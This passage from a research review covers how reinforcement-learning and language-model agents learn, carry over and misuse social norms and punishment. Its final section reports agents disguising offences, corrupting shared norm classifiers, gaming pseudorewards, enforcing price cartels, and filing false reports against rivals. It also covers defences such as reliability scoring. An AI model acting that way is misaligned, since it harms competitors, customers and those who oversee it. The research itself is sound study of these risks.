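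The reasons villagers state may also reveal little about the rule. In a sample conversation, four villagers complain that the call for apples ignores the elders' teaching about a diverse harvest, and then all four pick bananas.

### When nobody announces the rule

Wynn and colleagues tested newer modules in their debate setting, which has no Chieftain or altar. The hidden norm might be to use a certain symbol or to replace one word with an invented one. When a newcomer breaks it, the others reply only "No response", which doesn't reveal the norm.

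Even with a strong model and a record of the last ten debates, the newcomer's accuracy on the debate questions stayed below 30% unless it had a separate module for working out the norm. The researchers tried several designs for this module. One edits the newcomer's message to resemble the others' messages without stating a rule. Another writes down the rule and then applies it. A third contrasts accepted messages with refused ones. All of them helped, but how much depended heavily on the kind of rule and the underlying model.

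A written rule could still be wrong. In one case the real norm was to include a single symbol, but the module's written version also required a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were habits of individual agents. The Bayesian newcomer made the same kind of error with its nine extra rules. An agent that learns from what others do tends to infer too many rules, because most regular behaviour isn't a norm. Sanctions can help, since nobody punishes an agent for lacking someone else's habit. The modules that used refusals copied fewer habits, although they still copied many.

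Mistakes are easier to spot in a written rule. Anyone who reads the module's description will see that "velmish" doesn't belong there, whereas a similar error in a CNM classifier would show only in which others the agent zaps.

### Comparing the three

| | Private classifier (CNM) | List of stated rules (Oldenburg and Tan) | Public display (Trivedi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience needed | 50 or 100 million steps of classifier training | Up to 300 steps of watching, given a planner and the list | About 13 million steps to learn the game and the rule |
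| What brings agents into agreement | A shared record of sanctions | The same list and a view of everyone's actions | The same display and a matching bounty |
| How the rule changes | Designers retrain the classifiers | Agents see enough contrary behaviour, or someone edits the list | Someone changes the display |
| Who decides the rule | The group, partly by accident | The group, from the designer's list | Whoever controls the display |

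The step counts are not directly comparable, since the agents started with different abilities and played different games. The more important difference is that when the rule changes, CNM agents need many new sanctions to adapt, while an agent that has learned to use a changing altar needs one visit.

Stated rules work less well than one might expect if agents can learn only by watching. In the example of the uneaten apples, each apple left alone strengthens belief in the rule more than each theft weakens it. After 100 uneaten apples, an observer would have to see 148 thefts in a row before its belief fell below 95%. The update assumes that the rules never change, so the longer a rule has lasted, the longer agents take to notice that it has gone. Newcomers start with a belief of 5%, so a group that replaces its members can drop an old rule much sooner than one that doesn't. This may be part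 of the reason obligations disappeared from the groups with turnover.

Telling agents the new rule is much quicker. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden norm in *NormGym*, its success rate roughly doubled. But this works only for rules that someone can put into words. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people learn from experience and find hard to describe. A trained classifier suits implicit norms better, as long as violations are visible. Oldenburg and Tan likewise accept that agents may learn some practices best as habits.

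Public sources of rules have so far appeared mostly in small games, but the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes them for AI agents that do business on people's behalf. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down the standards, publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and run an online service that agents could query before acting. For instance, a retailers' association could rule that its members' agents must not drop a supplier at a politician's request. If the politician accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the rule may not settle the matter, so the service could pass the question to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide.

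Nobody has tested such a service, but the experiments suggest that running one would be easier than getting agents to enforce its verdicts. In the altar games, the bounty changed along with the display, so agents were rewarded for enforcing the new rule immediately. In Skymeadow, everyone ignored the Chieftain, who could announce a different fruit every round without changing what anyone picked. A public source makes a rule easy to change only if the group already punishes according to that source.

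## Whether learned enforcement carries over to new partners, places and rules

An agent that has learned to punish in one group on one map might fail elsewhere because the place looks different, the other agents behave differently, or the new group disapproves of different things. Researchers have tested agents under all three kinds of change, but they have measured punishment only in a new place, and only with a target directly in front of the punisher. They have mostly measured how much reward agents earn with unfamiliar partners, and whether a newcomer complies with unfamiliar rules.

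### A marked agent in an empty room

Köster and colleagues tested agents from the poisonous-berry game individually. They saved each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training, then put the agent in a small black room with one object in front of it. The object was the poisonous berry, the harmless taboo berry, one of four ordinary berries or a marked agent. A trial ended when the agent ate the berry or zapped the marked agent, or after 30 steps. Agents did not learn during these trials, and the researchers repeated each trial 20 times.

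Agents that had trained with a taboo learned to avoid the poisonous berry, while agents from populations without rules did not. Those that had trained with both taboos avoided the poison more and zapped the marked agent sooner than those that had trained with one. Populations that were quick to zap in the first 200 million steps were slower to eat the poison in the next 200 million. The correlation was −0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two, though the second could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

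Köster and colleagues call this "zero-shot generalization", meaning success in a new setting without further training. The agents had never seen an empty room, but the berries and the mark looked the same as in training. They did not have to search for an offender or give up food to chase one. The test also included no unmarked agent, so an agent that zapped anyone in front of it would have done as well as one that recognised the mark. Zap counts from the full game show that agents could tell marked agents from unmarked ones, but those counts come from the place where they had trained.

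The trials were useful for their main purpose of separating each agent's own habits from its reactions to others. They are much weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that enforcement is a general skill agents can apply to any norm. The researchers never gave trained agents a new taboo whose violators looked different, which would show whether the agents had learned to punish offenders or only to fire at one colour.

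### A new map

Sometimes a trained network fails simply because the map has changed. Li and colleagues trained reinforcement learners in *NormGym*, their simulated community with hidden norms. Each learner practised for a million steps in the same café, where it had to reach a target such as the counter or a seat and then leave. In a version with no penalty for collisions or broken norms, one type of network completed 100% of its goals in the café but only 23.7% on other maps, such as a library and a bank. The other type completed 98.3% in the café and 34.3% on the other maps.

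These agents only had to navigate, but an enforcer must also navigate to do its job. If it can't reach offenders on a new map, it won't punish anyone, however well it recognises offences.

### Strangers on a familiar map

Melting Pot's tests keep the map the same and change the other agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains why with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars must cope with being either most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival cars, because the company doesn't know which they will be. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without such tests, researchers may think agents are making progress when they are only adapting to one another's habits.

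A test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a "focal" population on a game.
2. They stop all learning.
3. They put some of the focal agents into the game with "background" agents that the focal agents have never met.
4. They average the rewards of the focal agents only.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test measures whether they keep cooperating alongside a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to recognise and follow the majority's conventions. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

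The same set-up would suit a study of enforcement. Residents that punish free riders should also punish a stranger who free rides, and a visitor should punish actions its hosts disapprove of, even if its old group approved of them.

Melting Pot draws the focal agents at random, so a population that relies on specialists may be tested without them. Suppose two of seven trained agents always clean the river and the other five never do. If a test draws five agents from this population, with repeats allowed, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁵, or about 19%. A population in which a few members do all the punishing would likewise risk being tested without them.

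The background agents are also trained networks, but their designers choose how they behave by rewarding them for particular events, such as cleaning, and combining the resulting behaviours with simple scripts. One background agent in Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning.

The 2021 tests covered 21 games and three learning methods, including A3C, which Vinitsky and colleagues used for their ordinary agents. Each agent trained for a billion steps, and some versions shared rewards while others were selfish. In two coordination games without punishment, some of the reward-sharing agents did as well among themselves as selfish agents did, but scored closer to random play among strangers. Defectors could exploit them because they had only ever met cooperators.

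The results are less informative for games with sanctions. Selfish agents in Clean Up did no better than random play, so they had no cooperation to carry over. Even agents trained directly on the test, with the same strangers, did not always get the top score in Clean Up or the open version of Commons Harvest, because they maximised only their own reward. The scores also measure food, not punishment, so a high or low score doesn't show whether a group punished free riders.

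Vinitsky and colleagues trained and measured their CNM agents in the same groups, so nobody knows how these agents would treat unfamiliar partners. This would be easy to test, because their groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on different colours. A researcher could freeze the classifier of an agent from a mostly red group and move the agent into a mostly blue one. The classifier would probably still predict disapproval of agents that plant blue, so the newcomer might zap the other agents for following their norm, and they might zap it for planting red.

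An unfrozen classifier could learn from the new group's public record, as in the example of a car learning a new city's driving customs. But the original classifiers trained for 50 or 100 million steps, while a single episode in Melting Pot's version of the game lasts 2,000, or 20 of the 100-step segments that the CNM trains on. Adapting within one episode would require a different kind of classifier.

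### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 tested many more agents with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted over 600 participants. The four games were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a version of the prisoner's dilemma and a game about territory. Teams could practise on 22 public tests, and the organisers ranked 23 teams on 51 other tests, with 80 episodes per entry.

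Eight of the 23 teams beat the best earlier agents. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 is better than the best baseline and a score below 0 is worse than the worst baseline.

The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learned behaviour. Its developers wrote a separate set for each game and improved the rules by watching where they failed. The rules included ways to tell teammates from strangers and to avoid places where an enemy could zap. Distinguishing agents by team is almost the opposite of enforcing a norm, which depends on what an agent has done.

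Teams that earned the most for their own agents often left the strangers with little, and the problem was worst among hand-written entries. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory. The ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards, so it did not penalise this behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should use several measures of welfare.

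The contest was also an easier test of transfer than it seems. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 final tests and could adjust their agents in response. The organisers suspect that the final tests resembled the public ones more than they had intended. Overall rank is also a poor guide to performance in any one game, because the top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others.

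A successor contest in 2024 used language-model agents in simulations written in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes its aim as measuring how well agents find opportunities for mutual gain with varied partners. This is again broader than enforcement.

### A new rule

*NormGym*, published in November 2026, tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar norm. Its 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on customs it has read about. The table gives an example from each of the four families of norms, with the share of café tests in which the three strongest models reached both goals without a violation.

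| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent in a marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

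The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, which holds six to ten agents at a time. At least one of the others ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. The model keeps a written statement of the norm it has inferred and its confidence in it. Li and colleagues then freeze the final statement and give it to the model in three new café episodes and three on an unfamiliar map, for a total of 300 test episodes across the 50 norms. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so a model can't comply by luck.

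On unfamiliar maps, the success rates were 51.3% for Opus 5, 40.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 150 episodes on each kind of map, the drops from the rates on familiar maps could be due to chance. A norm written as a sentence therefore seems to carry over to new maps much better than what the café-trained networks learned.

The four smaller models, Ministral-3-8B (the best of them), Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B, succeeded in at most 4% of tests on either kind of map. Models stronger than all seven, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were public by the end of November 2026, so 55.3% may understate what current models can do.

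### How people and reinforcement learners did

The human success rate of 88% isn't comparable with the models' rates, which are all far lower, because Li and colleagues report only the best human performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. The figure appears to mean that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 41% per attempt would be enough to produce it. The researchers used the human results only to check that people can solve the tasks.

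The reinforcement learners had one advantage over the language models, because each trained for a million steps under the norm it was later tested on. In the main version, they lost 20 points for a violation and 5 for a collision, and gained 10 for each goal. The two types of network succeeded in only 8.0% and 12.7% of café tests, and in 2.0% of tests on other maps.

The networks mostly learned to stand still. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of café tests they did nothing but wait. Waiting is safe when an agent can't tell what causes penalties, so a low number of violations is poor evidence that it has learned a norm. The penalties for breaking norms and for collisions changed together, so either could have caused the waiting.

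### Learning from sanctions on others

A newcomer that learned from every sanction it saw could discover rules without breaking each one itself. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, score how closely each written belief matched the true norm. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after other agents complied. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then kept breaking norms without learning much more. People, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

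In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly assumed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It kept this assumption from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 moves that would have broken such a rule and received no sanction. It revised the assumption only after the game penalised one of its own moves.

Part of the weakness may come from how the experiment presented the evidence. The model's memory covered its last ten steps, and Li and colleagues describe it as listing the positions of all agents but only the newcomer's own sanctions. The model also received a written notice when it was the offender. If sanctions on others appeared only briefly, as red crosses in the image, they would have been easier to miss and forget. Giving the model a written log of every sanction would show how much this mattered.

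The models also inferred too many rules, as Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer did. Opus 5 often finished with four or more, and 43% of all the rules it produced had no basis in the norm or the instructions. These extra rules do limited harm to a newcomer that only has to comply, since it may just take a longer route, but an enforcer that inferred the same rules would punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

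Copying was less of a problem here than in Wynn and colleagues' debates. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a harmless extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight.

Public sanctions might also teach observers how to commit the offence being punished. The CNM's public record, for example, contains what each potential punisher saw, so it could spread knowledge of an offence along with the group's disapproval.

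### Training a model to judge others

Li and colleagues also tested whether training could make a model better at learning new norms. They divided the 50 norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing, and trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, separately on each family. The gains in the full test were small. Even after the best training, which combined choosing permissible moves with judging other agents' moves, the model succeeded in only seven of 51 café episodes. After practice at picking the norm from a list, it succeeded in two. The trained models still learned almost nothing from sanctions on others during the test.

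The judging exercise is the closest *NormGym* comes to enforcement. The model saw what had happened so far, including past sanctions, and judged whether another agent's next move would break the norm. Half the moves were violations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Training raised accuracy from 53.4% to 79.9% on norms the model had not practised. A CNM classifier does a similar job but has to retrain when the norm changes, whereas this model could use the new evidence in its prompt.

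This is the best evidence so far that the ability to judge offences can carry over to new rules, although the new norms always came from a family the model had trained on. But the model is still far from enforcing rules reliably. As with the CNM's classifiers, most predicted offences would be false alarms if real ones were rare. If one move in 20 were a violation, and the model classified 80% of violations and 80% of permitted moves correctly, only about 17% of the moves it flagged would be violations. The researchers also couldn't test whether a newcomer would act on such judgements, because it can't punish.

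### People who watch others punish

People can carry a way of punishing from one kind of offence to another. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested this with 314 adults in Quebec in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. Each participant read 17 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as swearing at a children's daycare, and chose between doing nothing, gossiping about the offender, avoiding them and making a derogatory remark.

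Participants then read 22 different descriptions. For each one, they guessed how another person had reacted, then saw that person's real answer from an earlier study. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment, which was gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, everyone judged the original 17 offences again.

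| Punishment that participants mostly saw | Estimated chance of choosing it before | Estimated chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Avoidance | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Confrontation | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The change was small and fairly specific to the response participants had mostly seen. The estimated chance of gossiping rose by 3.4 percentage points among those who had mostly seen gossip, and by about 1 point in each of the other groups. The evidence for avoidance and confrontation was weaker, because the increase among those who had mostly seen each response was significantly larger than in only one of the other two groups. On the whole, participants did not come to see the offences as worse.

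Participants carried over a metanorm, a rule about how to respond to offences. They already knew that swearing at a daycare was wrong, so unlike the newcomer in *NormGym*, they did not have to learn a new norm. The study therefore comes closer to Köster and colleagues' claim that enforcement is a general skill, but it concerns choosing a punishment, not carrying it out. Participants also only said what they would do, so punishing took no effort and carried no risk of retaliation.

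The researchers recruited participants through Facebook, and 93% of them were women. All three groups saw others punish 19 of the 22 offences. Because no group mostly saw people do nothing, Désilets and colleagues can't rule out that some of the general rise in punishment came from answering the same questions twice.

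## How learned punishment can be misused

Once punishment affects rewards, agents can gain by manipulating it. An agent can disguise an offence, lead others to punish the wrong behaviour, punish for its own benefit or, where agents report one another, file false reports. Researchers have seen trained agents disguise themselves and punish for private gain, but the most detailed experiments on false reports used language models that had not learned to punish by playing the game.

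### Colour without work

In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues saw agents rapidly recolour berries once one colour had nearly taken over, apparently to avoid being mistaken for free riders.

The planting beam affects only berries of a different colour, and an agent changes colour only when it recolours a berry. On an all-red map, a grey agent can turn red only by turning a red berry blue and then turning it back, which leaves the map unchanged. The beam takes two steps to recharge, so this takes about four steps, in which the agent could have earned less than 0.2 points by eating. A second hit from the zapping beam takes away 10 points, so turning red is worthwhile if it makes a second hit two percentage points less likely.

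Some of these agents may have been willing to work but had nothing to plant, though a free rider could use the same trick. Vinitsky and colleagues mention the behaviour only briefly and do not say how common it was.

The new colour rule that stopped it also lets free riders pass as workers for longer. When one colour covers 90% of the sites and the agents share the berries equally, a single planting keeps an agent coloured for at least 530 steps on average. The agents could not have changed the rule themselves, because it is part of the game.

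The mark left by a first zap could also mislead punishers. Other agents can see it, so it appears in the images that train the norm classifiers. If some agents zap a rival twice to get it removed, marked agents are hit more often than unmarked ones, and the classifiers may learn to predict disapproval of any marked agent. Other agents would then earn pseudorewards for giving the second, more damaging hit to an innocent agent that had been zapped once for selfish reasons. Vinitsky and colleagues do not report how often agents zapped marked targets, so it is unknown whether this happened.

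### One agent's zaps in everyone's classifier

Every zap in the public record counts as an example of disapproval, whatever the reason for it. Suppose one of 16 agents always zaps a neighbour that stands beside a ripe berry, to take the berry for itself, and nobody else ever zaps in that situation. If all the agents have an equal share of the opportunities, 1/16 of them (6.25%) end in a zap. With an overall zap rate of 2%, the formula for an ideal classifier's output gives

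0.0625 × 0.98 / (0.0625 × 0.98 + 0.9375 × 0.02) ≈ 0.77

This is well above the 0.5 threshold for disapproval, so every agent would earn the pseudoreward for zapping neighbours beside ripe berries, although 15 of the 16 had never done so.

This is a derivation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that the classifiers reach their ideal output, that training weights zaps and non-zaps equally (as the paper's appendix describes), and that the 2% includes the selfish agent's own zaps. If the situation makes up a tenth of all opportunities, about 10 of the 32 zaps in each training sample come from this one agent.

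The table varies the example, with the overall zap rate still at 2%.

| Who zaps in this situation | Zap rate there | Ideal output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent of 16, always | 6.25% | 0.77 | Disapproved |
| 1 agent of 16, a third of the time | 2.1% | 0.51 | Disapproved |
| 1 agent of 16, a quarter of the time | 1.6% | 0.44 | Approved |
| 1 agent of 100, always | 1% | 0.33 | Approved |
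| 3 agents of 100, always | 3% | 0.60 | Disapproved |

At this zap rate, one agent can create a norm by itself in any group of fewer than 50. In a larger group, it needs accomplices or must encounter the situation more often than the other agents do.

The selfish agent's incentives change too. In Allelopathic Harvest, it loses 0.4 in pseudoreward for each zap while its classifier predicts approval. Once the prediction changes, it gains 0.2 per zap. The penalty for punishing out of line with the group then no longer restrains the agent that caused the problem, and others that copy it strengthen the pattern.

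Balanced training makes this so easy. If the code pooled all the examples into one average, the threshold would be a zap rate of about 40%, and at least seven of the 16 agents would have to zap every time to reach it. But the classifier would then also miss the faint early patterns from which useful norms develop. Public sanctions create a similar trade-off, because they give each classifier more examples but also spread one agent's bad examples to the whole group.

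Freezing the classifiers prevents later corruption but preserves whatever they have already learned. In Allelopathic Harvest, the freeze probably comes after 100 million of about 500 million steps. Before then, agents are still exploring and competing for food, so selfish zaps may be common. An agent could zap selfishly until the freeze and then let others do the zapping, since they would still earn pseudorewards for it. A frozen classifier also can't learn to recognise a disguise that agents discover later.

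One possible defence is to have the classifier treat a situation as disapproved only if several different agents have zapped in it. The public record already includes who fired each zap, although the classifier does not use this information. This defence would stop a lone agent but not a group of accomplices, and nobody appears to have tested it with these agents.

### Punishing everything

An agent can also exploit the pseudoreward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* uses the CNM for comparison in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a five-by-five grid. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Both CNM agents ended up punishing every action. They earned pseudorewards but never learned to collect coins, and their total return was very low.

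With two agents, each supplies about half of the record. If both punish everything, the record contains only punishment, so their classifiers predict disapproval for any behavior, and every punishment earns a pseudoreward even when the punished agent did nothing wrong.

This was a rival team's version of the CNM, tested over five seeds. The paper cites Yaman and colleagues for it, but it describes pseudorewards for punishing in line with the group, which fits the agent built by Vinitsky and colleagues. It does not give the pseudoreward's size or mention freezing the classifiers. A pair of agents is also an extreme case. In the original experiments, groups of 16 CNM agents zapped no more than ordinary agents did, so CNM agents do not inevitably punish everything.

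### Punishment that protects a cartel

Sometimes punishment benefits the group that uses it at the expense of outsiders. In a cartel, sellers keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, define collusion as a pattern in which threats of punishment keep agents' payoffs above the competitive level, while a third party is worse off than under competition. In a market, the third party is usually the customers.

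*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a direct test for such threats. Tran and Yu copied a running market with two sellers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's response with its behaviour in the original. When the sellers were simple Q-learners, the other seller responded with a price cut 1.3 times as large, and the seller forced to cut lost money.

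They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against scripted rivals, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. In the first run of each kind, the results were:

| Rival in training | Profit with a copy of itself (competitive level = 1) | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's last price | 1.50 | None | Yes |
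| Repeatedly undercuts the model | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No |

The two pairs had almost the same prices and profits, but only the second pair enforced its high prices. The model had learned to match price cuts because doing so was profitable against a cheating rival, though nobody had trained it to run a cartel. The enforcement was fragile. Only four of nine seeds produced pairs that enforced high prices, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

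The same kind of test would suit the zapping games. Researchers could copy a saved episode of Allelopathic Harvest, make one agent plant the wrong colour, and see whether its neighbours zap it more than in the original. This would help separate punishment from competition for food, which researchers cannot do from zap counts alone.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes similar behaviour in pairs of trading agents that each have to sell all their shares by a deadline. Selling quickly lowers the price for both. The researchers froze the policies of ten trained pairs and forced one trader in each to depart from the pair's usual pattern on its first trade. In all ten pairs, the other trader then sold more over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first still had shares to sell. The punisher's average payoff hardly changed.

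Second-order free riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, makes useful punishment hard to sustain in larger groups. It is not an obstacle in a cartel of two, because each member gives up very little by punishing and there is no third member to do it instead.

Sivachandran and Paleja propose a penalty for agents whose behaviour depends on whether a rival has just defected:

adjusted reward = game reward − λ × D

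D measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the two cases, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent chooses between a low and a high price. If it picks the low one with probability 0.9 after a rival's price cut and 0.1 otherwise, D is 0.8. The penalty, combined with a second technique that steers learning towards competitive play, substantially reduced collusion in two standard market games.

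However, D does not depend on who benefits from the punishment. An agent that zaps free riders and spares workers also has a high D, so the same penalty would discourage useful enforcement. A designer therefore has to know that punishment is harmful in a particular market before adding the penalty. A company that profits from collusion has little reason to add it to its own agents.

### Extortion and retaliation

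A punisher can also use threats to take more than its share. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained with M-FOS, a 2022 method for influencing how other agents learn, discovered extortion strategies on their own. Human theorists had identified these strategies only within the previous fifteen years. An extortionist in a repeated game cooperates just often enough to make full cooperation its partner's best response, while keeping most of the gains. If the partner cooperates less, the extortionist does too.

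Targets may also retaliate against those who punish them. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarises experiments in which people could do this. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. In public-goods experiments with sixteen participant pools, people often punished contributors, and in some pools this cancelled the benefit of punishment.

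How easily trained agents can retaliate depends on the rules of the game. In the poisonous-berry game of Köster and colleagues, an agent that hits back at an unmarked punisher loses 20 points, and agents soon learned to avoid zapping unmarked targets. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that retaliates loses only the time it takes to fire. However, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and the target may not have seen its attacker, because it can see only one row behind itself. Vinitsky and colleagues count zaps by the target's colour, so their counts don't separate retaliation from other zaps.

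If free riders in a CNM group did retaliate, they could also corrupt the classifiers. The record would count each retaliatory zap as disapproval of how the punisher looked, and many punishers have the colour of a worker. If retaliation raised the zap rate for workers above the group's average, the classifiers would start to predict disapproval of work.

### False reports

On many online platforms, agents can't punish one another directly but can report offenders to whoever runs the platform. Ye and Steinhardt studied this with language-model agents in three simulations, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

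- **Marketing:** each agent writes posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites.
- **Chatbots:** two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- **Fishing:** agents harvest fish from a shared lake, which collapses if they take too many.

Half the agents in each group were meant to behave badly. In the main version, the researchers made these agents by fine-tuning a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations or to reporting. They fine-tuned the other half on good advice and secure code. They gave every agent a list of norms and told it to report violations. At first, any report immediately removed its target, which earned nothing from then on.

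The models trained on bad data broke the norms more often in all three simulations. In marketing and chatbots, a much larger share of their reports were also false, and agents that had broken no norm were removed almost as quickly as those that had. One model that gave its reasons wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In fishing, where removing an overfisher protects an agent's own catch, the models' reports were mostly accurate.

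Ye and Steinhardt point out that in marketing and chatbots, any competitor can attract users, so an agent gains by removing a competitor whether or not that competitor follows the norms.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly. In marketing, false reports also increased when the researchers doubled the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, but not when the number of competitors increased.

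The instructions may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Agents rarely reported anyone in pilot runs of the chatbot simulation, so Ye and Steinhardt told them, in a single sentence, to think about how to improve their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. This instruction doesn't explain the difference between good and bad agents, since both received it, but it may have increased the total number of strategic reports.

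### Scoring the reporters

One remedy is to have a small language model check each report before the system removes anyone. But an agent whose false report fails the check loses nothing and can try again in the next round. In another version, the system removes agents whose reports fail the check, which punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse.

Ye and Steinhardt's preferred approach is to score each reporter's reliability:

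reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of valid reports the agent has filed and f is the number of false ones. Every agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for its target, and the system checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent therefore triggers a check. After two valid and two false reports, an agent has a score of 4/7, so it takes two of its reports to trigger one.

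In the escalating version, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The same agent now has a score of 4/14, and it takes three of its reports to trigger a check. Escalation makes it harder to hide false reports among honest ones. With the plain score, an agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false without falling below 2/3 if it files the valid ones first, but with the escalating score it can make only nine false.

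The table compares how well each method separates agents that broke norms from those that didn't. A value of 1 means the method does no better than removing agents at random, and higher values are better. The first three columns of results are for the models trained on bad data. The last column is for models that the researchers explicitly told to misuse reports.

| How the system handles reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots, told to misuse reports |
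|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checks each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Checks, and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Plain reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Ye and Steinhardt tested twelve settings, combining the three simulations with four kinds of bad agents. The escalating score ranked first in four settings and second in seven. It was far from the best when the bad agents filed so many false reports that removing false reporters caught them quickly. The score is therefore a reasonable choice when a platform doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

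Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When the researchers raised the weight of the first false report from 1 to 3, 5 and 7, with four seeds per weight, the result in one chatbot setting went from 4.43 to 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. They attribute such jumps to variation between seeds.

The escalating score also penalises honest agents that file many reports, because old mistakes never stop counting. An agent whose reports are valid 95% of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Mistakes by the checking model have the same effect, since they make valid reports count as false. Fifteen rounds are probably too few to reveal this problem.

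The mathematical analysis assumes that an agent files a fixed proportion of false reports. It doesn't cover agents that watch their own score and adapt, or groups that coordinate. A few agents in the simulations tried to recruit others to report a competitor. Attackers might also learn to deceive the model that checks the reports, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test this.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested two coordinated attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. Most of the language models tested still earned more than the attackers, because they compared public reports and discounted the false criticism. A larger coalition would be harder to resist, since this defence needs enough honest reports for comparison.

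### What applies to agents that learn by playing

Ye and Steinhardt prompted or fine-tuned their agents rather than training them in the simulations, so their results don't show how often reinforcement learning would produce false reports. But the incentive is the same, and an agent that gains by removing a rival can discover this by trial and error, without any bad training data. The agents in the harvest experiment by Perolat and colleagues learned to zap their competitors this way.

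*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) provides the closest evidence on false reports from trained agents. Ten agents played a donation game, in which each can give something up so that another gains more. They also shared their opinions of one another as gossip. The level of cooperation was 0.726 when agents had to report their opinions truthfully, but 0.47 when they could manipulate what they reported. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

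Reliability scores would be harder to use in a CNM group. Ye and Steinhardt's system can mark a report as false by checking it against a written list of norms. A CNM group has no such list, since an offence is whatever its members tend to zap. The nearest equivalent would be to give less weight to agents whose zaps often disagree with other agents' classifiers. In the ripe berries example, each of the selfish agent's entries would need less than about 0.3 times the weight of any other agent's before the classifiers stopped predicting disapproval.

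This weighting would also protect harmful norms. If a group had settled on planting blue berries and punished anyone who planted red, an agent that zapped blue planters instead would lose its influence, even if the group would earn more by switching to red.
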